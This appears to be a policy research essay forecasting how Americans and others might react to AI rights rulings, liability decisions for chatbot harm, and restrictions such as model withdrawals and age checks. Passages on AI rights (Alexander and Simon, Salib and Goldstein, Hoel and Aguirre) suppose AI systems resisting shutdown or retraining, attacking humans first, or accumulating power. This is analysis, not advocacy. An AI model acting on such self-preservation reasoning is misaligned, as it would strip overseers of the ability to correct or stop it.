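| Supports welfare standards for sentient AI | 59% | 51% |
| Thinks some AI is already sentient | 18% | 17% |

People have become more worried about AI and less concerned for its welfare, with no net change in their beliefs about whether it can feel. In 2026, 85% wanted AI to be subservient to humans. In the 2023 survey, 38% supported legal rights for AI.

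The rise in support for a ban may be smaller than it looks. Between those two dates, support was 62% in 2023 and 66% in late 2024, which suggests a steady climb, but the institute's researchers have also published a figure of 69% for 2023, apparently from a different question.

Survey results also depend on the sample. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares answers to the 2024 questions from 1,099 adults in a nationally representative sample and 1,510 people recruited through Prolific, a website where researchers find participants. Only 57% of the Prolific sample supported a ban. Prolific participants also expressed less moral concern for AI, so friendlier attitudes toward AI alone don't explain their lower support for a ban. Many studies of attitudes to AI minds rely on Prolific.

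Another survey found much less support for a ban. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, questioned 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024 about AI systems with "subjective experience", defined as the ability to perceive and feel from a single point of view. Among the public, 31% agreed that governments should ban such systems and 41% disagreed.

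Part of the gap arises because the AIMS percentages leave out everyone who answered "no opinion". If we likewise drop everyone in the Dreksler survey who neither agreed nor disagreed, support for a government ban rises only to 43% (31 ÷ 72). The wording probably accounts for much of the rest. "Sentient AI" may remind people of films in which machines rebel. People also seem to care who makes the decision, since 41% of the public in the Dreksler survey agreed that developers should never choose to build such systems, compared with 31% who supported a government ban. Legislators should therefore be wary of treating the 69% as a mandate.

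Dreksler and colleagues also asked what an AI system should receive if people were confident that it had subjective experience. More people agreed than disagreed that others should respect it, that the law should protect it and that people should care for it as they do for pets. Support was lowest for autonomy, for civil and political rights such as voting, and for "computing rights" such as access to energy. People were much keener on protecting animals and the environment than on protecting AI. Their support for protecting AI was closer to their support for protecting businesses. They agreed most strongly that the system should be accountable for what it does.

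The median member of the public gave a 5% chance that any AI system had subjective experience in 2024 and a 30% chance for 2034. The median person wanted to be 67% confident before giving an AI any moral consideration. A court that protected an AI system today would be acting on a possibility that most people find remote, even if many of them accept protecting AI in principle.

### Why Caviola expects division

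Caviola argues in *AI rights will divide us* that society will split over AI rights instead of gradually settling on an answer. People have several motives for denying AI systems rights. They tend to favour their own group, and AI systems are very different from humans. Companies could earn trillions from AI workers they own, and would lose that money if the AI systems owned themselves. People worried about safety may fear that free AI systems would take power from humans.

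On the other side, Caviola expects many people to form strong bonds with AI companions and conclude that they deserve protection. Some AI systems might also ask for rights. Developers can build systems that seem human but lack the inner workings scientists associate with feeling, or systems that have those workings but don't seem human, so appearances could conflict with expert opinion. In a revised version, *AI Consciousness Will Divide Society*, Caviola adds that there is no agreed way to measure consciousness. This is the best reason to expect a long dispute, because new evidence may not settle it.

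Experts already disagree about whether AI could be conscious and whether it will ever need rights. In a survey of philosophers that Caviola cites, 39% thought future AI systems might be conscious and 27% thought it implausible. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) reports that among people who work on AI and language technology, 42% strongly rejected the idea that AI would ever need protections like human rights. Another 17% rejected it less strongly and 21% were neutral, so at most 20% accepted it.

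People can disagree in a poll about an imaginary AI system without being socially divided over it. Many of them have never had to choose between an AI's welfare and something they want for themselves. Opinion has also moved against AI since 2021. If that continues, most of the country could agree on refusing AI rights, with a small, passionate minority in favor of them. Caviola's prediction depends on whether AI companions win people over faster than other experiences of AI put them off. So far they haven't. The Sentience Institute found that Americans felt less socially connected to AI in 2026 than in 2023, even though they used it far more.

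### The argument over personhood

The public will probably hear about AI rights through arguments that specialists are already having. These arguments draw on a basic distinction between natural persons, such as humans, whose rights the state must recognise, and corporate persons, such as companies, which have only the rights the state gives them and which the state can dissolve.

In *The Rights Monster*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2026) oppose giving AI the status of either a natural person or a corporation. They argue that a natural person must have a unified conscious experience that lasts over time and includes pleasure and pain. They think current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious at all. Even if one were, many copies may run at once, so it would be unclear who the person was. They oppose corporate status because they expect almost any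 right to lead to others until humans have lost control. They want a human in charge of every AI system, and they want developers to favour designs that are unlikely to be conscious.

The best argument for their position is that AI systems can be copied. If AI systems could vote, a company could create a million voters overnight, which would make elections meaningless. Their claim that "almost any" right would lead to that result is weaker. Laws against cruelty protect animals without giving them property or votes, and a similar law for AI systems would not obviously give them any power.

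Pope Leo XIV raised a different objection in October 2026, when he told AI scientists that rights or legal personhood for AI systems risked obscuring human responsibility, Catholic World News reported. His concern resembles the Oklahoma sponsor's worry about accidents, and people can share it whatever they think about machine consciousness.

Several prominent critics fear that rights would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous AI. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, reply that the law could allow a shutdown even if some future AI systems were natural persons. They distinguish a kill switch, which deletes a system, from an off-switch, which suspends it and stores everything needed to restart it. Because a suspended system can continue later, suspension preserves its right to go on existing. Courts already let governments restrict people's liberty for public safety,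 for example through quarantine, if the restriction is no harsher than necessary and the person can challenge it. American courts decide how much procedure to require by weighing what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how much extra safeguards would reduce it, and what the government needs.

Under Alexander and Simon's scheme, a trusted monitoring system without rights would suspend an AI that showed signs of danger. A board of humans and AI persons would then review the case, and an agent would represent the suspended AI. They also suggest that an AI with a firm legal promise of being restarted would have less reason to resist being switched off.

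Alexander and Simon show that AI rights and an off-switch are compatible in principle, but they are less convincing about how their scheme would work under pressure. They accept that a suspension that never ends amounts to deletion, so a dangerous system would keep getting hearings, and each one could release it by mistake. The promise might also fail to reassure an AI if voters could elect a legislature that would break it. Alexander and Simon do not want rights for current systems and see their proposal as a fallback in case someone builds an AI that qualifies for them.

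Alexander and Caviola take a position between these two. They do not think today's language models should be legal persons, but they call the exclusion bills premature because nobody knows which rights or duties would be useful for more advanced agents. Some might help assign blame when no human is clearly at fault. They prefer narrow bans, such as on AI voting or human-AI marriage, and small trials of limited legal status. They concede in AI Frontiers that property rights could help a rogue AI accumulate power. Nobody has tried giving AI systems legal status, so neither they nor Hoel and Aguirre have direct evidence about whether it would make the systems easier or harder to control.

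Governments may also give AI systems some of the powers of a person without calling it a right. Hoel and Aguirre report that Delaware is exploring a type of company that an AI agent could run entirely by itself, and Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed non-human corporations. The existing exclusion laws do not specify whether a non-person can run a company. In *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, published by the conservative Institute for Family Studies, Ehrett (2026) expects that lawyers could also argue by analogy from the rights companies already have. A change in company law would probably provoke less public anger than a ruling about suffering, but it might give AI systems much more power.

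### If a state court protected an AI system from harm

Suppose a company in a state without an exclusion law plans to delete an advanced AI system, and an advocacy group sues to stop it. The state's highest court decides that the system may be able to suffer. It orders the company to store the system instead of deleting it, and forbids treatment that would count as cruelty if the system were an animal. The AI gets no right to own property, vote or stay switched on. The court relies on common law, so the legislature can override the decision.

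Welfare standards for AI have the support of 51% of Americans, which suggests that about half accept the principle of protecting it. But most of these supporters doubt that any existing AI can feel, so many would think a court that granted AI rights had been fooled. Few people on either side care much about the subject now. The most committed are probably those who object to AI on moral grounds, and they would oppose the ruling.

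The court could have avoided some of the trouble by ordering only that the company keep a copy while the case continued, without deciding whether the system could suffer. The ruling makes the company pay for storage and give up some control over its product, but other residents lose nothing, which makes it very different from a fuel charge or a seat-belt interlock. However, the only beneficiary is a machine that most people believe has no feelings to protect.

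The ruling would have many organised opponents. Religious conservatives have draft bills ready, AI companies would want to keep control of what they own, and some AI safety campaigners would see the ruling as a step towards machines that nobody can switch off. These groups rarely work together, and each could reach people the others could not. Most residents would first hear of the ruling from one of these groups, or from a headline about a court giving rights to a robot.

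The public's reaction might be limited because opponents could reverse this one ruling without attacking other AI laws, and because people's reluctance to hurt an AI may not depend on believing that it can feel. PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds*, an interview with Caviola, mentions experiments in which people refused to "harm" an AI in economic games even though they thought it was not conscious. A rule against cruelty fits this reluctance better than property rights would. Harris's lower estimate of backlash for rulings on farmed animals is consistent with this.

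The probabilities in the table are rough judgements from the earlier cases, with no formula behind them.

| Type of reaction | Prediction | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | Within six months, support for protecting sentient AI falls at least 5 points further in the state than elsewhere | 40% |
| Opinion | It falls at least 10 points further than elsewhere and stays down for two years | 15% |
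| Countermobilisation | Within six months, an organised campaign to overturn the ruling begins | 95% |
| Countermobilisation | Within two years, legislators in at least five other states introduce new exclusion bills | 90% |
| Statute | Within two years, the state passes a law that reverses the ruling | 60% |

The predictions about opinion compare the state with the rest of the country because support for AI welfare is already falling. It dropped 8 points in five years, so a drop of about 3 points over two years could happen without a ruling. Among the earlier rulings, only *Furman*, on the death penalty, came close to causing a large, lasting shift of opinion against the court. That would suggest a figure below 15%, but opinions about AI are less settled than opinions about marriage or abortion were, and could move further in either direction. Confidence in both figures is low.

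The predictions about countermobilisation warrant high confidence because it has already started, even though there is no ruling to oppose. Many of the new bills in other states would appear even without a ruling, so they would be poor evidence of its effect.

The prediction about a statute deserves moderate confidence. Four of the 12 states with exclusion bills had passed one by September 2026, and a real ruling would give legislators much more reason to act than a hypothetical one. However, a court willing to protect an AI is more likely to be in a state whose politicians are also sympathetic. The chance of a reversal within two years depends heavily on the ruling's legal basis, and would be nearer 15% if the court had relied on the state constitution.

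### If users lost an AI they loved

A backlash could also come from the other side. Suppose a company decides to delete a popular AI companion. Some of its users ask a court to stop the deletion for the companion's own sake, and the judge dismisses the case because the state has an exclusion law.

These users lost nothing when the exclusion law passed, and most of them probably never heard of it. The deletion is a loss to them, and the reaction to *Dobbs* shows how strongly people can respond to one. Caviola notes that millions of people talk every day to companions such as Replika, and that many describe the relationship as romantic. A few thousand grieving users could lobby more effectively than a large majority with a mild opinion, as motorcyclists did when they won repeal of popular helmet laws.

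Still, attachment does not reliably turn into support for rights. The people in Verasight's survey had all used AI for emotional support, yet they were split over AI rights. *Americans Don’t Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It* (Gault, 2026) reports that people dislike AI more as they interact with it more. This may describe two national trends, rising use and rising dislike, rather than changes in individual users. It also seems to conflict with the finding by Eriksson and colleagues that people who have tried a use of AI tend to accept it more. People who love their AI companions could easily be a small exception to the growing dislike.

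The users would also need someone to pay for a campaign. The company that deleted the companion might do so if a regulator had ordered the deletion, but it has no reason to fund a campaign against its own decision. A rival might pay if it hoped to win those customers over.

Users seem likely to organise a campaign within six months (about 75%). National support for AI rights is unlikely to rise by 10 points or more over the next two years (about 5%), and the state is also unlikely to repeal its exclusion law in that time. There is perhaps a 30% chance that some state would respond within three years with a consumer law, such as one requiring companies to give notice before deleting a companion or to let users keep a copy. These estimates are all less certain than those for the court ruling, because no earlier case is very similar.

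A consumer law of this kind would protect the user's relationship with an AI without giving the AI rights, so legislators who voted for an exclusion bill could still support it. The law would help only the AI systems that people get to know. Caviola expects people to feel little sympathy for the far larger number that work in the background, much as they care for their pets but overlook the animals on factory farms.

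## How might the public react to decisions on liability for AI harm?

When Dreksler and colleagues asked Americans how to treat an AI system that could feel, people agreed most strongly that it should be accountable for what it does. Current law cannot hold an AI system accountable, because the system cannot be a defendant or pay compensation. When it hurts someone, a court must either hold a person or company liable or leave the victim with the loss.

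### Who pays under each rule

Suppose a clinic's chatbot tells a patient to take twice the correct dose of a medicine, and the injury costs $100,000. The clinic never checked the chatbot's advice, and the patient ignored the label on the bottle. A jury puts 30% of the fault on the clinic and 10% on the patient. The other 60% comes from a flaw in the AI model, which another company developed. If the state divides costs by fault, the clinic owes $30,000 and the patient bears $10,000. The main liability rules differ on who pays the remaining $60,000.

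| Rule | Who pays the $60,000 |
|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer, if the patient proves it was careless, for example because it skipped tests |
| Product liability | The developer, if the patient proves the model was defective, even if the developer was careful |
| Strict liability for all AI harm | The developer, without proof of carelessness or a defect |
| Immunity for developers | The patient, even if the developer was careless |
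| Liability of the AI system itself | The AI system, up to whatever money or insurance it has, and the patient bears the rest |

Product liability is often closer to negligence than the table suggests, because many courts call a design defective only if the maker could reasonably have made it safer. A court could also treat the chatbot like the clinic's employee, and then the clinic would pay the $60,000 as well. A few states still refuse any compensation to a victim who was even slightly at fault, so this patient would get nothing there.

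In 1944, the California judge Roger Traynor made the classic argument for strict liability, that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among its customers. The main objection is that developers might raise prices or withdraw useful products. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that no American jurisdiction has a strict liability rule for AI products, though a draft bill in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for some unintended harm. The European Union will apply strict product liability to AI released on or after 9 December 2026, but victims there will still have to show a defect.

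### The chatbot lawsuits

Lawsuits about chatbots and suicide are the main way American courts are working out which liability rule applies to AI harm. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion app Character.AI, after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She also sued the company's founders and Google.

The defendants argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words, much as courts had protected songs and games that families blamed for suicides. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech, and she let most of the case go ahead, including product liability claims about the app's design. Her decision did not bind other courts, and no appeals court reviewed it because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to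 settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen the case. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the defendants settled four other cases.

Nine months later, Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy. It had more than $50 million in debt and an opening bid of $20 million from Disney for its assets, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. High development costs were the main cause, though the company also cited possible liability from lawsuits. When a developer cannot pay, victims may receive little compensation even under a rule that favours them.

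The largest group of cases now involves OpenAI. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company in August 2025 for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's reply that ChatGPT had not caused his death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also said he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. Other plaintiffs blame ChatGPT for violence against third parties. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone. The free-speech defence has not been ruled out in that case.

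State governments have also sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October, following one by Florida in June. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making false claims about safety, which is usually easier to prove than a claim that a chatbot caused a particular death. All eight states voted for Donald Trump in 2024, so suing AI companies is not only a Democratic cause.

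No jury seems to have decided a chatbot case yet. The closest precedent is a $6 million verdict against Meta and Google for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that the trial judge refused to overturn it.

### Whom people blame

Few polls have asked who should pay for AI harm, so the best evidence on public attitudes comes from experiments. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) asked British and American participants to read stories in which an AI system hacks bank accounts, then rate each party's blame from 0 to 100. When the user had only asked the AI to make money, the AI's average rating was 78 and the user's was 45. When the user had told it to hack the accounts, the user's average was 87 and the AI's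 was 47.

In another version, the AI asked a human to make money and the human decided to hack the accounts. The human's average was 94, compared with 74 for an AI that made the same choice. People apparently blame machines, but less than they would blame a person.

The researchers then added a developer who had either skipped safety tests or ignored their results. Participants saw the developer as a major cause of the losses and the user as less of one, while their view of the AI hardly changed. Blaming the AI evidently did not stop people from blaming its developer.

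A jury has less freedom in assigning blame, because its percentages of fault must add up to 100 and the AI cannot be one of the parties. In an experiment with 199 Americans acting as jurors, Nguyen and colleagues studied what happens to the share of blame that people would give the AI. Of those who passed a comprehension check, 36% put some fault on the AI system in at least one of two cases. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the blame again.

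One participant first assigned 10% of the liability to the victim, 40% to the company providing the AI, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. After the instruction removed the AI, the participant assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. The change helped the company. On a $100,000 loss, the victim would bear $25,000, compared with $10,000 if the company had absorbed the AI's share.

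That was an extreme response. In 71 of the 97 cases where someone had blamed the AI, the company did not take on the AI's whole share. But often people had scaled up everyone's share in proportion. The victim's or user's share rose by more than a proportional amount in 26 of 95 cases (27%). The participants came from Prolific, whose users differ from the general public in their attitudes to AI. In some of the stories, the company had also done little to cause the harm.

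Participants' tendency to blame the AI was almost unrelated to whether they thought AI systems could plan or feel, so someone can blame a chatbot without wanting it to have rights.

### Suing the AI itself

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that advanced AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. They propose these rights to protect people, so their argument does not depend on whether AI systems can suffer. They imagine an AI whose goals conflict with ours. People would want to shut it down or retrain it, and it would have reason to resist, so each side would have an incentive to attack first.

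Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side gets 3 if neither attacks. If only one side attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets 0, and if both attack, each gets 1. Attacking is better whatever the other side does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0, so both sides attack and end up with 1. Now suppose they can trade, which raises the value of peace to 6 for each side. Attacking a peaceful partner is now worse than leaving it alone, but attacking is still better if the other side is about to attack. Trade therefore keeps the peace only if each side trusts the other not to attack.

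Large-scale trade requires enforceable contracts and property. An AI with property also has something to lose, so the threat of a lawsuit could discourage it from harming people, as it does with companies.

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017) that companies could use artificial persons to shield themselves from liability. In the clinic case, the developer might put $5,000 in the chatbot's name and tell the patient to sue the chatbot. The patient would collect $5,000 of the disputed $60,000.

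Legislators could respond by requiring AI systems to carry insurance, or by holding both the AI and its developer liable. Neither would undermine Salib and Goldstein's argument, which depends on the AI having something at stake but not on the company being exempt from liability. Holding the company liable would become harder to justify as AI systems became more independent, as they would under Salib and Goldstein's proposal, because a company that no longer controls an AI or receives its earnings can reasonably object to paying for what it does.

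Legislators have mostly treated liability for AI harm as a matter of stopping people from evading blame. Under Kentucky's exclusion bill, as Buczek describes it, a person could not escape punishment just because they had used AI to carry out a crime. Few people would object to that, and most courts would probably reach the same result without a new law, as they would with any other tool. Carro and Lagnado's experiment presents a harder case, in which the user asks for money and the AI chooses to steal it. A rule against using AI as an excuse does not settle whether that user, the developer or nobody has committed a crime.

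### How businesses cut back liability before

American courts have expanded companies' liability before. In 1963 the California Supreme Court made manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, and most states followed within about fifteen years. During those years, patients also sued doctors more often.

Doctors, insurers and manufacturers organised against the lawsuits in a campaign known as tort reform, after tort law, which covers compensation for harm. In 1975 California limited what victims of medical malpractice could receive for pain and suffering to $250,000. Businesses and professional groups founded the American Tort Reform Association in 1986, when insurance prices were rising, and many states limited damages or lawsuits around that time. California's cap stayed the same until a law passed in 2022 raised it. By then, inflation had removed more than four-fifths of its value.

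The campaign relied heavily on stories about greedy plaintiffs, which William Haltom and Michael McCann studied in *Distorting the Law* (2004). Their best-known example is Stella Liebeck, a 79-year-old woman who spilled McDonald's coffee on herself and won almost $2.9 million from a jury in 1994. Newspapers widely reported the size of the award but said much less about her third-degree burns, the roughly 700 earlier burn complaints about the company's coffee, or the judge's decision to cut the award to $640,000.

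Haltom and McCann think the reformers persuaded people partly because reporters wanted short, surprising stories about individuals, and many Americans already believed that people should take responsibility for their own accidents. Research on how the courts usually worked didn't fit what reporters wanted or what many Americans believed, so it got far less coverage. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work by Valerie Hans that fits this account. Hans found that jurors held companies to a higher standard than individuals but were also suspicious of people who claimed to be injured.

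It is difficult to tell how much the stories changed public opinion, since Haltom and McCann mainly studied the stories and the news coverage. Organisation probably mattered more, because doctors and insurers knew exactly what lawsuits cost them, while most future victims of malpractice had no idea they would need the right to sue. Public opinion still mattered, because legislators would have found it harder to limit compensation for victims whom voters regarded as deserving. In Texas, a constitutional amendment allowing such limits needed voters' approval in 2003 and passed by only 51% to 49%.

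AI companies would struggle to tell the same kind of story about the current lawsuits, because many of the victims are children. OpenAI's defence in the Raine case does point to personal causes, but few politicians would want to repeat that argument in an advertisement. The industry would have a better story if a small start-up went bankrupt because it was held liable for harm that occurred after a customer ignored every warning.

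Liability would also have organised defenders. AEI, a think tank that favours free markets, notes that many law firms are building practices around suicide cases involving AI. These firms earn money from successful claims, so they have a reason to oppose caps on liability and the means to do so. Victims of AI harm are therefore less isolated than the people helmet laws would have saved.

### If courts made developers pay, or let them escape

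Suppose a large state's highest court hears a family's lawsuit over the death of a teenager who had talked with a chatbot for months. The court might hold developers strictly liable for harm their chatbots cause, or it might hold that developers owe users no duty of care for what a chatbot writes, in which case the family would get nothing. The state legislature could change either rule.

The ruling for the developer would probably anger more people. They would see a grieving family and a rich company that escaped paying, and the experiments suggest that people readily see developers as a cause of harm. Many already distrust technology companies.

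A recent Supreme Court decision suggests how quickly activists could respond to a ruling on AI liability. Roll Call's *Supreme Court sides with Monsanto over cancer warning* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Court blocked thousands of state lawsuits against Monsanto, the maker of the weedkiller Roundup, because federal regulators had approved a label without a cancer warning. The Trump administration had supported the company. *Supreme Court Roundup ruling re-ups MAHA midterms threats* (Borst and King, 2026) reports that on the day of the ruling, activists in the Make America Healthy Again movement, many of whom had supported Trump, threatened to punish Republicans in the midterm elections. Members of Congress also began planning a response. These reactions show that activists were angry, but they don't show that public opinion shifted.

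A ruling for strict liability would anger fewer voters but face richer opponents, conditions similar to those in which tort reform began. The costs would fall on a few companies that already fund political committees, while most of the people the ruling would help do not know that they will be harmed.

The probabilities below are again rough judgements.

| Type of reaction | Prediction | Developers strictly liable | Developers escape |
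|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | Within a month, a poll finds that more residents disagree with the ruling than agree | 20% | 80% |
| Opinion | Views on developer liability move at least 10 points further against the ruling than elsewhere, and stay there for two years | 5% | 10% |
| Countermobilisation | Within two years, opponents spend at least $10 million on undoing the ruling | 80% | 30% |
| Statute | Within two years, the state passes a law that reverses or limits the ruling | 40% | 45% |

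The two predictions about opinion differ because most residents may already believe that developers should pay for AI harm. A ruling that lets developers avoid paying could then make people furious without changing their views, so it would not be a mass opinion backlash. The estimates for new statutes are close because money would help efforts to limit strict liability, while public anger would help efforts to restore the right to sue. Confidence is moderate for the predictions about spending and low for the rest.

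The legal basis for a ruling could matter more than its outcome. If the US Supreme Court ruled that the First Amendment protects chatbots' output, no ordinary law could restore the families' claims. Congress could undo a ruling based on a federal statute, like the one on Roundup, but that would be difficult even in the new Congress. Democrats will have a 56–44 majority in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but most bills need 60 votes there, and the president could veto any bill that passed.

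The forecast would be wrong about public anger if developers responded to strict liability by withdrawing their chatbots from the state, because millions of users would lose something they rely on and would know which court to blame. Polls showing that most people never heard about the ruling for the developer would also count against the forecast, since liability law is usually obscure and few cases involve a child's death. The strongest evidence against the forecast of organised opposition would be large AI companies accepting strict liability, perhaps because they could afford the insurance and their smaller competitors could not. Opponents of the ruling would then lose their richest donors.

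## How might the public react to restrictions on AI?

If developers withdrew their chatbots from a state to avoid liability, users would lose them just as they would under a legislative ban. Other restrictions would leave every existing chatbot running. The public's reaction therefore depends heavily on who notices a restriction first.

| Restriction on | Examples | Who notices first | What they lose |
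|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers, who build the most capable models | Licences, pauses in training, blocked releases | A few companies and their investors | Income from products not yet on sale |
| Users | Age checks, bans on companion chatbots, withdrawn models | People who use the product | Something they already have |
| Sites | Moratoria on new data centres | Builders, landowners and local governments | Construction work and tax revenue |

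When a regulator refuses a licence for a new model, people can keep using the old ones. Some would have been better off with the new model, but nobody can tell who they are or what they missed. That makes licensing easier to defend than helmet laws, whose supporters couldn't name the riders they would save. Most of the opposition would come from developers, because they know exactly what a delay costs them.

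More than a billion people use AI, many of them every day. People who lose access to an AI app notice immediately and can usually find out who restricted it.

### When a service disappears

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns, and the service returned about four weeks later. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a new version of some software on a given day fell by about half from 2.4% in the first two working days, then recovered. Programmers who listed no organisation showed no reliable change, and neither did broader measures of output. *Beyond Code* (2025) puts the immediate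 drop in Italian developers' productivity at 8.7%, which is probably closer to the overall effect.

Many Italians seem to have bypassed the block on ChatGPT. On the first working day of the block, Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make users appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) reports that developers also complained online about losing part of their daily routine. Neither the searches nor the complaints show what Italians thought of the regulator. ChatGPT was also only four months old, so few people depended on it yet.

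Users protested for much longer over GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model known for its warm manner. OpenAI chose to withdraw it, so the protest shows how users react to losing a model but not how voters would treat a government that took one away. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025. *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave it back to paying subscribers after users objected. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026).

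In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 original posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between August 2025 and March 2026. Briefly's *More than 20,000 sign a petition for OpenAI to resurrect GPT-4o* reports about 21,900 signatures. These are small numbers for a product with hundreds of millions of users, and a few devoted people can write thousands of posts.

Attachment was only one reason for the protest. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) describes people who had built their work around GPT-4o's habits and resented losing the choice of model. Users also objected to a less visible restriction. From September 2025, OpenAI's system could move an emotional conversation to another model, regardless of which one the user had picked. In the *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), campaigners called GPT-4o's final retirement a "calculated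 breach of trust".

When OpenAI removed GPT-4o, users could not get it back with a VPN, because the model ran on OpenAI's computers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reports that some of them tried to build a substitute. The campaign to restore the model succeeded in August, when OpenAI had removed it without warning. It failed in February, when users had two weeks' notice and OpenAI had made its newer models friendlier. Most users had also moved on by then, so it is hard to say how much difference the notice made.

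Companies have restricted minors too. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. OpenAI now estimates whether users in most countries are under 18. There is no good measure of how many teenagers objected to either change. Even if very few did, that would be weak evidence of how adults would react to losing a companion.

### Age checks in the United Kingdom

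Age limits on websites and social media are the closest legal tests of how the public might react to restrictions on AI. On 25 July 2025, rules under the UK's Online Safety Act began to require sites with pornography and some other harmful material to check that visitors were adults. YouGov found that 80% of Britons supported the rules just before that date, 69% about a week later and 75% eight months later.

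Support seems to have dipped slightly and then recovered, though part of the dip may come from differences between the questions. Advanced Television's *Survey* (2025) notes that the question that produced the 80% figure mentioned only pornography sites, while the later one covered any site that might contain pornography. Critics also accused YouGov of wording its questions to favour the law, so it tried several versions in its later survey. Support was 79% when the question stated that every visitor would have to verify their age.

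People who had encountered an age check were less supportive, but 63% of them still approved. Among men from the two youngest adult generations who had encountered one, 47% were in favour and 48% against. They may have been less keen on the rules to begin with, so the checks did not necessarily change their minds.

Supporters may also expect the inconvenience to fall on others. Ipsos' *Britons back Online Safety Act’s age checks* reports that 69% backed the checks, but only 14% would submit proof of age to a pornography site.

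Many people in the UK evaded the Online Safety Act's age checks. VPNs became the most downloaded apps on Apple's UK store, and daily VPN use temporarily doubled to around 1.5 million people. Particle.news' *UK Survey Shows Kids Bypassing Age Checks Under Online Safety Act* (2026) describes a survey in which 32% of children aged 9 to 16 had bypassed a check and 26% of parents had allowed it.

More than half a million people, just under 1% of the population, signed a petition to Parliament to repeal the Online Safety Act. The government refused and has since extended the law. A further Act in April 2026 amended it and committed the government to more action on children's access to social media (DLA Piper, *Online Safety Act*, 2026). The UK is now preparing to ban under-16s from social media, according to the regulator Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026).

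### Australia's ban for under-16s

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. *Early days, early insights* (2026), a report by the regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, compares surveys of children aged 10 to 15 and their parents from just before the ban took effect and about three months after.

| Measure | Before | After |
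|---|---|---|
| Parents who support the ban | 68.6% | 68.1% |
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who say most people their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parents who feel pressure to allow what other parents allow | 22.6% | 17.3% |

The share of children with an account fell by only about a fifth. Half of those who kept one said the platform had not yet asked their age, so most did not need a VPN. The perceived norm changed faster than personal support for the ban, as happened with same-sex marriage after *Obergefell*. That could help the ban last, since parents who feel less pressure from other families may find it easier to refuse their children an account.

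Support for the ban remained high even after people could see that many children were still using social media. *Most under-16s still using social media despite ban* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a survey of parents, teachers and young people in which 76% backed the ban, although 78% of under-16s were still using the platforms. The 78% figure is higher than the regulator's partly because people can use some platforms without an account. In another Australian survey by YouGov, 56% said that stricter enforcement and age checks would make the ban more effective.

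The government also blamed the companies. In *Stronger powers and double the penalties for world-leading social media law*, Prime Minister Albanese and Communications Minister Wells proposed doubling the maximum fine to A$99 million. The lower house passed the bill on 1 July 2026. The Senate sent it to an eight-week inquiry (Maguire, 2026, *Australian bill strengthening under-16 social media ban delayed for inquiry*). The opposition said the government had "fumbled" the original law, a complaint about how the ban works rather than a demand to end it.

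American drivers also evaded the seat-belt interlock, yet Congress banned it. One difference is that the interlock stopped drivers' own cars, while the Australian ban fines only companies, not children or their parents. The people who lost most in Australia were also too young to vote. In Britain, many adults who disliked proving their age to a pornography site probably did not want to campaign about it. Adults who lost an AI system they used for work would have no such reason to keep quiet, so the reaction would probably be stronger than it was to either law.

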